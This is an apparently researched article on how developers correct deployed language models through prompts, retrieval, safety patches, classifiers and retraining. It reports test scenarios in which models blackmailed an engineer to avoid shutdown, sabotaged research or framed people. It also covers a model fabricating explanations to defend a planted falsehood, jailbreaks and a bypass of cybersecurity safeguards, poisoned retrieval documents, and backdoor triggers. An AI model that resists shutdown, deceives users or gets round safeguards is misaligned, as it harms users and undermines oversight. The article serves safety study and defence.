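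One possible reason is that the shares in the attention formula add up to one, so every new token reduces the correction's share. If the correction gets 1,000 times as much attention as each other token, it gets half of the total among 1,000 other tokens but only a tenth among 9,000. Real models have many heads and can often find a relevant sentence in a long text, so this is at most part of the explanation.

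These results probably overstate the risk to a corrected fact, because a ban on pronouns applies to every sentence, while the Fendorol line matters only when the drug comes up. The decline may also level off, since *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) found that models under pressure stopped getting worse after the second turn. Reminders might help too. In SEQUOR, replacing an old constraint with a new one restored compliance to its first-turn level, although compliance then declined faster than before.

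Instructions can also contradict one another. Developers therefore train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which *IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes as a rule that determines which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict. Usually the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks documents and tool results. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested how well this works by placing conflicting instructions in five positions, including the system prompt, the user's message and a saved note. When both instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either. In two families of Qwen models, sending the first line as a system message did not protect it. No model respected even a two-level ranking in as many as 95 percent of usable replies.

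Developers often add new lines at the end of a long prompt. If the order effect also holds for statements of fact, an old line near the top giving Fendorol's limit as 40 mg could override the correction below it. It is therefore safer to delete the old line than to leave it in and add a correction.

Users may contradict the correction too. *IHDec* (2026) found that models' adherence to system instructions fell most when the user contradicted them twice. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites research showing that models often adopt the user's view under sustained pressure, and Slocum and colleagues' prompted models often gave up a claim when another model argued against it. So a patient who keeps insisting the box says 40 mg may talk the assistant out of the right answer. The wrong reply then stays in the conversation, and *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that models rely too much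 on their own earlier replies, which spreads errors from turn to turn.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

In a paper published in November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger tried to make a model hold facts from its prompt as firmly as facts learned in training. They generated about 10,000 false facts, along with documents that treated each one as true. They placed each fact in a special tag before its document and computed the training loss only on the document, so the model, Qwen3-8B, learned to write as if whatever the tag contained was true. They then put unfamiliar facts in the tag and counted the answers that used those facts without mentioning their source.

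This belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. It rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of facts $N$. A line through the last two results gives

$$\text{belief rate} \approx 0.65 + 0.105\,\log_{10}\frac{N}{100}$$

so each tenfold increase in training facts added about ten percentage points. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably helped. On facts from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after 100 training facts and 0.6 after 4,000.

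The beliefs were weaker when a simulated user told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted its answer. The original model held on to a false fact from its prompt in 0.6 percent of these conversations, and the trained model did so in 47 percent. Further training, which rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the tag, raised this to 55 percent. Models given a separate round of document training for each fact held on to it more often.

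After one training run, a developer could make each later correction by writing a sentence. The training hardly changed scores on three general benchmarks, and the model remained better at telling real things from invented ones than models trained on documents about a single fact.

The method did worst on events after the model's training data ended, and many corrections concern such events. A 27-billion-weight model acted on the tagged fact at a rate that reached about 0.9, but the rate at which it did so without citing the prompt never rose above 0.2. Sutradhar and Roger count a citation as a failure because they want the model to treat the fact as its own knowledge. Someone correcting a dose might prefer the citation, since an assistant that gives 20 mg and mentions the notice in its instructions provides both the right answer and its source. The push-back test better indicates whether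 such a correction would hold.

Whoever writes the prompt could also use the method to plant falsehoods. One trained model was given a tag saying that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. When a user cited Apple's own history page, the model invented a 2006 rebranding of Apple's headquarters to explain the discrepancy. Sutradhar and Roger also measured how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the models' internal signals. The training almost eliminated these words for false statements in the tag. The measure also fell from 1.74 to about 0.3 for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, so the training seems to have weakened a check on everything in the system prompt.

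A drug company that built an assistant on such a model could have it describe a risky product as safe, and users couldn't tell from the answer where the claim came from. Sutradhar and Roger present the method as a research tool, not a method for deployed models. A developer who deployed it anyway would at least have to stop users and retrieved documents from writing in the tag, and keep a record of every fact placed there.

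### From the regulator's notice to the answer

Retrieval gets around the limit on space by adding a correction only when a question seems to need it. The software first builds an index. It splits the documents into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers $d$ that reflects its meaning. When a question arrives, the software converts it into a similar list $q$ and searches for the passages with the highest cosine similarity:

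$$\cos(q,d) = \frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

It then inserts the best matches into the model's input, and the model writes an answer.

To correct the Fendorol limit this way, the developer adds the regulator's notice to the index. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the search finds the notice for 95 percent of questions about the limit, and that the model follows it 90 percent of the time when it has it. The chance of a correct answer is then

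$$0.95 \times 0.90 = 0.855$$

or 85.5 percent. In 5 percent of cases the notice never reaches the model, and in 9.5 percent the model has it but doesn't follow it. The patient will probably hear "40 mg" in both cases, but they call for different repairs, one to the search and the other to the instructions or the model. If an answer depends on two corrected facts with the same odds, and the failures are independent, the chance of getting both right is only 73 percent.

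### Missing and overlooked documents

Retrieval can make answers worse when the collection doesn't contain what the model needs. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, giving two models excerpts from medical guidelines slightly lowered their scores. In some answers, the models declined to say which cells HIV infects because the excerpts did not mention it. After the researchers removed questions where the models had pointed out such a gap, retrieval improved the smaller model's answers to complex questions but still harmed its answers to simple ones. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) also reports that models sometimes abandon a correct answer from memory after a search returns nothing.

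The search may also miss relevant information that is in the collection. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical experts check each step of a typical system on 200 questions. Only 21.8 percent of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31 percent of the questions none was. The passages covered 40.7 percent of the facts that a good answer needed. The models also overlooked many of the relevant passages. GPT-4o cited 48.5 percent of them, and Llama 3.1 8B cited 27.4 percent.

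The experts rated 68 percent of GPT-4o's answers as factual without retrieval and 62 percent with it. With retrieval, the models also left out facts that they had otherwise included. When the search missed the evidence for a fact, Llama's chance of mentioning that fact fell from 46.7 to 39.4 percent.

Kim and colleagues then rewrote the search queries and filtered out irrelevant passages. In a further test, these changes improved average accuracy over ordinary retrieval for all nine models, but the two strongest still did no better than without retrieval. This is weak evidence against using retrieval for corrections, because most of the questions were about established medicine, which strong models have already learned. Retrieval would be much more useful for a dose limit that changed last month.

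A small, carefully chosen collection of documents helps retrieval. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system that searches about 300 clinical guidelines from NICE, which issues them for England. One model's answers scored 99.5 percent for faithfulness to the guidelines, 64.7 percentage points higher than without retrieval, though a few answers were still unsafe. A developer could likewise keep its corrections in a small, separate store rather than among thousands of loosely related documents.

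### Old leaflets and false articles

Adding an updated document to the index is not enough if the outdated one stays there. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) covers 317 changes to official advice or rules in medicine, law, software and platform policy. The study added one outdated document to questions that a model had answered correctly. In the main comparison, this overturned 30 percent of the Llama model's correct answers and 37 percent of the Qwen model's. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

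The same open models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100 percent of trials, so they could use retrieved evidence. But they couldn't judge whether it still applied, and dates hardly helped. The models changed their answers little when given the same document and question with two different current dates, one before the advice expired and one after.

Stating the expiry worked far better in large models. When the prompt included the date the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Swapping the models' internal signals for the current date between two prompts changed their answers to match, which is good evidence that the models were using the date. A developer who can't delete the old Fendorol leaflet should therefore add to it that the limit no longer applies and when it ended.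 Favouring newer documents in the search results reduced the errors by only 4.6 to 10 points, and it works only if their recorded dates are accurate.

Leaving two conflicting documents in place is especially risky when one of them is a correction. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites earlier findings that models tend to prefer the passage that agrees with their training. For Fendorol, that passage would be the old leaflet.

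Some retrieved documents are false from the start. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four small artificial internets containing 15,476 articles and placed one plausible but false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 percent, although true articles were still available and the model could keep searching for up to 100 rounds. It rarely looked further, and it remained confident in its wrong answers. The subjects were invented, so the models could not check the article against their own knowledge. They might be harder to fool about a familiar drug. Still, an assistant that searches the open web can pick up a false dose from anyone who gets a page to the top of the results.

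### When the document and the weights disagree

A correct document that reaches the model must still prevail over what the model learned in training. Jeripity Venkata tested this on five models with 450 questions about stable facts, such as who directed a film. The input contained one sentence with a false answer, so following it was a mistake, but a true correction would have to override the weights in the same way. The figures show how often the models followed the sentence:

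| Model | Sentence shown alone | After the model had given its own answer | The same, for the best-known subjects | When told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

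Four of the five almost always followed the sentence when they saw it alone. Most followed it less often once they had given an answer of their own, especially about subjects with many Wikipedia readers. If a patient asked about Fendorol, got the answer "40 mg", and only then pasted in the regulator's notice, these results suggest the model would be less likely to follow the notice, and least likely if the drug were famous.

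The wording of the instruction had the largest effect. When the prompt told the models to answer only from the document, they followed the false sentence almost every time. When it warned that the document might contain errors and told them to use their own knowledge, the first three models in the table rarely followed it. Telling a medical assistant to rely only on retrieved notices would therefore make corrections more reliable, but it would also make the assistant likely to follow a false notice. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise warns that trusting the context blindly and relying only on memory can both do harm.

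The way a document is written can also affect whether a model follows it. In 2021, Longpre and others found that models ignored a document that contradicted what they had learned about 47 percent of the time, while in 2024 Xie and others found that models followed such a document about 96 percent of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the documents. Longpre's team replaced a name in an existing passage, so the rest of the text still fitted the old answer, whereas Xie's team used passages written to support the new one. If this explanation is right, a developer should rewrite the whole Fendorol leaflet instead of changing 40 to 20 and leaving a schedule of two tablets a day below it.

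Sometimes the model doesn't read the document. In tests with familiar encyclopedia articles, *The Library Theorem* (2026) found that a model often produced an answer from memory before opening the right page. In one setting, the model didn't open any page of content in most runs.

### Supplied text against weight edits

Despite these weaknesses, retrieval has done better than weight editing in direct comparisons. He, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, tested a simple version called Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR). It stores each correction as text and searches for those closest to the question. The model picks the relevant one, or none, and then answers with that text in its input. These are the scores for Llama 3.1 8B after all the corrections in one standard question set:

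| Method | Corrected question | Reworded question | Unrelated questions | Questions that depend on the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| ROME | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| SCR | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

SCR had a higher average score than every weight-editing method in every setting. The settings covered four models, including one trained for reasoning, and corrections that described whole events instead of single facts.

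SCR did not score best on every measure. On a second question set, it cut Llama 2's score on unrelated questions from 29.7 to 11.6 percent, a worse result than WISE's, probably because the model accepted stored facts that had nothing to do with the question. Questions that depended on a correction were also difficult. Llama 3.1 8B answered only 53.8 percent of them correctly even when the researchers supplied the right fact directly, without a search. A better search alone would therefore not fix most of the wrong medication plans.

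The test was also easier than real use. Its store contained the facts needed to answer the questions and no outdated leaflets, and no model had more than eight billion weights. Unlike weight edits, SCR made each answer take longer. He and colleagues suggest that retraining may be more reliable when a large amount of knowledge has changed.

Guo, Sun and colleagues, in *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, tried to improve answers that depend on several facts. In one example, a system must identify who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The model suggests Mozart, but the search returns a sentence about Saint-Exupéry writing *The Little Prince*. The system wrongly treats this as a contradiction, replaces Mozart with Saint-Exupéry, and gets every later step wrong.

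Their own method explores several sets of intermediate questions in parallel. It also uses a small separate model to check whether a retrieved fact is relevant to the answer, because language models tend to rely on what they learned in training instead. With Llama 3 8B, the method answered 53.1 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 4.0 percent for ROME. Its score fell to 27.9 percent on a reworded version of the questions with longer contexts.

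### Questions that never trigger a search

The evidence supports using retrieval instead of updating weights for facts that someone can list in advance and that a user's question clearly points to. In Thede and colleagues' tests with half a million changes, retrieval also did better than the weight editors they tested. But a person or system has to trigger a search when a question needs one, and many assistants rely on the model to do this.

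In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested five commercial models on 200 questions about recent news and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90 percent of the news questions but only 1 percent of the others. Mistral Small searched on 20 percent of the news questions, although it answered 38 of those 39 correctly. However, Mistral was instructed to search only for current or obscure information, while GPT-5 mini never received that instruction because of how the test software worked.

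The better models' success depended partly on how the questions were worded. More than half of the news questions contained a clue such as a year or the word "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored each model by roughly the share of questions with a successful search minus the share for which the model failed to search. The two better models scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with such a clue and 0.57 to 0.58 on questions without one.

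A question about Fendorol would probably be harder than the news questions, which were about facts the models had never learned, so a model could detect that the information was missing. A question about the drug's maximum dose looks like general knowledge, because it contains no date and the model already has an answer. The test rewards models for not searching in such cases, and a model that doesn't search would keep answering 40 mg.

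The developer could instead have the software search before every answer. This is slower and costs more money, and *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models better at answering answerable questions but worse at declining unanswerable ones. A medical assistant could search whenever a question names a drug, which would cover direct questions about Fendorol.

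But a user might only ask what to take for back pain. Because that question doesn't name Fendorol, the search is unlikely to return the notice, and the assistant might recommend 40 mg from memory. A second search, based on the draft answer, could catch the mistake because the draft names the drug. It would be less likely to help a user who asks which of their medicines could explain an abnormal liver test. If the assistant rules out Fendorol from memory, the draft may not mention it, and the second search may miss the notice too.

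## Safety fixes between model versions

Fendorol's old dose limit has one correct replacement, but a fault in the assistant's behavior usually has no single correct fix. Suppose the assistant answers anyone who asks how many tablets would be dangerous. A nurse treating an overdose needs that answer quickly, but someone in despair may type the same question and need a different conversation. The developer has to change how the assistant tends to respond, including in conversations that nobody listed in advance.

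A safety fix can fail by letting harmful replies through or by blocking harmless ones. An assistant that refused every question about painkillers would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful ones, so a useful test must include harmless questions too.

The quickest fix is again a change to the system prompt. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, it found that some of their responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. Anthropic largely fixed the problem by updating the claude.ai app's system prompt, and said it was also working to address the problem when training future models. Businesses that build their own products on the model write their own system prompts, so they do not get these fixes automatically.

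### A learned prefix

A system prompt has to consist of words, but a model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. A training program can search for embeddings that match no word at all but steer the model better than a short written instruction. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, used this technique, known as prompt tuning, to make what they call safety policy patches. Their patch for Llama 2 7B consists of 50 invented tokens with 4,096 numbers each, which is tiny compared with the model's 6.7 billion weights:

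$$\frac{50 \times 4{,}096}{6.7 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.003\%$$

The software places this prefix in front of every input and does not change the model's weights. The team intends the method for a company that has already shipped a model to customers and has access to a safer one. Its customers would download a file of less than 5 megabytes instead of a new model of about 13 gigabytes.

Training the prefix takes two stages. First, the safer model answers a set of prompts, and gradient descent adjusts the prefix $P$ until the old model tends to write the same answers. The next stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$: a good one, $y_w$, from the safer model and a bad one, $y_l$, from the old model. It minimizes

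$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid P, x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid P, x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the old model assigns to an answer, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when adding the prefix makes the good answer more likely or the bad one less likely. Both stages were necessary, since imitation alone produced fluent text that was hardly safer, and training on pairs alone produced safer text that read badly.

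Arif and colleagues tested the patches on toxic language, gender stereotypes about professions, and compliance with harmful requests. In the toxicity test, each model completed a set of prompts that tend to draw out abuse, 25 times per prompt. The figures show how many prompts led to at least one toxic completion:

| Model | No fix | Written instruction | Learned prefix | Safer reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
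| Llama 2 7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Aya 23 8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The prefix could do better than the reference model because the team trained it on the least toxic of that model's answers. In the other two areas, it brought the models close to their references. The written instruction was only "Generate safe responses", so a more careful system prompt might narrow the gap. The prefix also made the text less natural. For Llama 3, perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to another model, rose from 8.0 to 14.4.

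A company would soon need a second patch, and the method worked poorly with more than one. In a separate test on Llama 2, 43 percent of prompts still led to toxic text with the toxicity prefix in place. Averaging that prefix's parameters with those of the gender-bias prefix raised the figure to 100 percent. It was 83 percent when a second prefix was trained to work alongside the first, and 58 percent when a single prefix was trained on both problems in turn, with old examples mixed in. Arif and colleagues conclude that patches can be combined by joining them together, but these results do not support that. The 43 percent is also hard to reconcile with the 12.5 percent in the table, since the model and the type of prompt are the same.

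A LoRA add-on with about 200 times as many parameters as the prefix reduced toxicity by 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the prefix. The prefix is therefore efficient, at least on the models tested, which had 7 to 13 billion parameters. The three main tests used single prompts and did not cover long conversations, in which ordinary instructions lose influence, or assistants that use tools.

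### Filters and their two kinds of error

A filter is a crude way to correct a fact. A rule that blocked every reply containing both "Fendorol" and "40 mg" would also block a reply saying that the limit for Fendorol used to be 40 mg. A trained classifier is more useful for correcting conduct, because it can consider the rest of the conversation.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic trains its filters from a written set of rules, which the company calls a constitution. The rules might allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making a banned chemical. A language model generates many examples of allowed and forbidden conversations, and the filter learns to tell them apart. To update the filter, staff revise the rules, generate new examples and retrain it.

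According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) from 86 to 4.4 percent. But it increased computing costs by 23.7 percent and raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, made the filter much cheaper by screening in two stages. The first is a probe that reads the model's own internal signals $h_t$ at each token and estimates the probability of harm:

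$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

During training, the team averages the probe's scores over a window of tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. The probe adds almost no computation because the model computes $h_t$ anyway. If the probe flags an exchange, a larger classifier evaluates the question and answer together, and the system combines the two results. The probe can therefore be oversensitive without inconveniencing users, since a flag only triggers this second check.

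An earlier design, with a small classifier in place of the probe, shows where the money goes. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on roughly a tenth of the traffic. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{10} \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

units, and the small classifier accounts for 77 percent of it. Replacing it with a nearly free probe helped make the final system eight times cheaper again. It adds about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

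In a trial that did not affect users, the final system flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues describe this figure as the share of all traffic flagged, while Anthropic calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries. The two rates are nearly the same if almost all traffic is harmless.

Anthropic tested the filters by paying people to attack them with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team counted an attack as a high-risk failure if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

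| Filter design | Attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One large classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe, then large classifier and probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The failure counts are too small to rank the newer designs, although the last row shows the best result. If the final system failed as often as the one above it, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 failures on average, and one failure or none would occur almost half the time. At the first version's failure rate, one failure or none would still occur about 12 percent of the time. The evidence for the lower cost and lower refusal rate is stronger than the evidence for better protection. People have found ways around successive safeguards, and Anthropic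 thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant.

OpenAI also screens in stages. According to *Exstill* (2026), small classifiers decide which exchanges a slower reasoning model should assess, and that assessment sometimes runs separately from the reply to avoid delay. If the assessment finishes after the user has seen the answer, it can only help the developer detect the problem. OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model in external deployment, which it says takes significant computing power.

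### A filter as an emergency repair

The figure of one flag in 2,000 doesn't apply to the most capable models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the newer one counts sessions rather than single exchanges and the filters covered more subjects.

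Within days of the launch, Anthropic had to update one of these filters. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the model for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality. It then trained a new classifier, which it announced on June 30, and access returned the next day. Bove (2026) also reported the suspension and return in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

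The new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. This figure covers only that technique. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Reducing false alarms took longer. At launch, the filters diverted almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results, to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of work in which staff rewrote the rules, consulted experts, remade the training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In the company's tests, the August update reduced these diversions by about 85 percent. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions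 per session.

The improvement may not carry over fully to a stronger model. Anthropic made Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards more cautious because the model's abilities had grown, although false alarms remained below their level at Fable 5's launch. A filter also doesn't remove knowledge from the model's weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

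### Training the fault out of later models

Further safety training changes a model's weights, but the customer usually receives the result as a new model. One well-documented case began with Claude 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 and models from other companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic addressed this in later models.

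The evidence pointed mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training, rather than to safety training rewarding the behaviour by accident or training for other skills encouraging it. Almost all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests had the model working on its own with tools such as email. The team thinks that in these unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

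Training on similar scenarios in which the AI resists temptation helped surprisingly little until the examples also explained why it resisted. The table gives the average rate of harmful choices across three tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
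| The same, with more reasoning about values | About 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

The advice examples worked as well as a set 28 times larger, even though a person, rather than the AI, faced the dilemma in them. Their quality depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, a document describing the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have.

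A low score on the original tests could still be misleading, because training on close copies of a test can improve the score while the wider problem remains. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was never trained on them.

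For Opus 4.5 and later models, Anthropic used broader material, including synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, such documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although none targeted the test scenarios. Anthropic also added descriptions of tools to its safety exercises, which helped even though the model never needed the tools.

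Opus 4.5 scored 0 percent on the blackmail tests and the related scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues say only that the work took several months; Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 were released about six months apart. Anthropic does not change the weights behind a released model identifier, so the training did not fix Claude 4, and customers got the improvement by moving to a newer model.

### How far safety training reaches

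The same examples can teach a model different values, depending on which documents it was trained on beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences. The first copy's documents attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical chats that expressed those preferences. Afterward, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

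The team then trained models on documents that explained rules of conduct and the reasons for them, followed by examples of good behaviour. In tests where an AI agent could do harm to avoid replacement, this reduced misbehaviour from 68 to 5 percent in one Qwen model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Neither the documents nor the examples alone reduced it nearly as much. However, one model did almost as well without the documents when it was trained on enough examples that included written reasoning, so the main benefit of the documents may be that training needs fewer examples.

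Explanations also made one model less likely to misuse its rules. After training on rules alone, it reinterpreted its safety policy to justify harm in 20 percent of cases. Adding detailed sub-rules lowered this to 12 percent, and explaining the reasons lowered it to 2 percent. A developer that wants its medical assistant to be careful about overdoses should therefore teach it why a nurse and a person in despair need different answers.

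OpenAI reported a much less encouraging result in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. It trained a model similar in size to its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well. A second copy trained on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third skipped this step. OpenAI then trained all three on tasks such as mathematics and programming using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers.

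The documents changed the models' answers to multiple-choice questions that resembled the training material. In more realistic chats, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs and the one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs acted similarly on most tests, and both did at least as well as the model trained without them. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. On some tests, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs.

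Two differences between the studies help reconcile these findings. OpenAI left out safety training after the documents to isolate the documents' effect, and Li and colleagues had already found that documents alone did little. OpenAI's documents also described AIs choosing well in particular scenes, while Anthropic's explained a whole set of principles. OpenAI's result is strong evidence against relying on documents alone, but weaker evidence against combining them with examples.

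It is less clear whether safety training survives later training on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, but the exercises in that experiment also rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's exercises were not designed to do so, and the effects of its documents tended to fade. Neither experiment tested fine-tuning a finished assistant on a customer's own data, so a hospital that fine-tuned one on its records would need to repeat the safety tests afterward.

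### Removing knowledge from a model

Unlearning aims to make a model lose a piece of knowledge or an ability, such as a patient's address that it memorised from its training data. Unlike a filter, it tries to leave nothing to block. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, describe unlearning and editing as versions of the same problem. Both look for new weights $\theta'$ that minimize

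$$L_{\text{change}}(\theta') + \lambda\, L_{\text{keep}}(\theta') + \mu\, R(\theta', \theta)$$

where $L_{\text{change}}$ measures how far the model is from the desired answers on the target subject, $L_{\text{keep}}$ measures unwanted changes elsewhere, and $R$ penalizes large changes to the old weights $\theta$. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the balance. In editing, the desired answer is a new fact. In unlearning, it is a neutral response that favours no particular answer.

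Luo and colleagues tested the result by asking about the target directly, in reverse, in comparison with alternatives and through chains of related facts. They also looked for contradictions and checked whether unrelated knowledge was intact. They compared AlphaEdit with an unlearning method called ReLearn on 13 models with 1 to 123 billion weights, using questions on biology, economics, history and physics.

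Editing often changed related facts by accident, while unlearning mostly failed to spread beyond its target. After unlearning, a model might refuse to give the patient's address but still name her when someone asks who lives on her street. Unlearning did less damage to the model's general performance, perhaps because it changed less. But in these experiments the team trained ReLearn to replace old facts with new ones, so the results are better evidence about updating knowledge than about erasing it.

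A neutral answer also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Researchers have sometimes recovered edited facts from a model's weights, and unlearning may likewise only suppress what the model knows. A stricter test would be to teach the model the removed subject again and compare how many examples it needs with how many are needed by a model that never learned it. If the model that never learned it needed 500 examples to reach a certain score and the treated model needed only 20, most of the knowledge was probably still there.

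### Comparison with software patches

The word "patch" suggests more certainty than any of these methods provides. Software patches fail too, but an engineer can usually trace a failure to particular lines of code, read the change and see which other parts of the program depend on it. A model has no faulty line to replace. Kutasov and colleagues traced blackmail to a gap in the training data, and the remedy was more training rather than repairing specific weights.

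The developer may not know what kind of fault its model has. In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) consider a company that receives one report of a harmful answer. The cause could be a weakness in the model's safety training, or it could be a backdoor, which is a fault that someone plants by poisoning the training data and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Gao and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on the reported case often suppresses that case without fixing the underlying fault.

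Their method looks for the trigger by measuring how strongly each token in the reported prompt affects the probability of the harmful answer. If $L$ is the negative log-probability of that answer and $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, the score is

$$S_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_i} \right\rVert$$

The software splits the tokens into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and treats the high-scoring group as the suspected trigger. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests whether or not they contain those tokens, while penalizing changes to the model's other answers. Gao and colleagues report that this removed backdoors and kept the models useful. This method is the closest of these to debugging, although it finds the words that set off the fault rather than where the fault lies in the weights.

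Tests cannot prove that a fault has gone either. If a model fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent tests, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves reasonably plausible:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures in a million similar conversations. This limit holds only if real conversations resemble the tests. Kutasov and colleagues therefore say that Opus 4.5's score of 0 percent reflects their current tests and does not guarantee safe behaviour everywhere.

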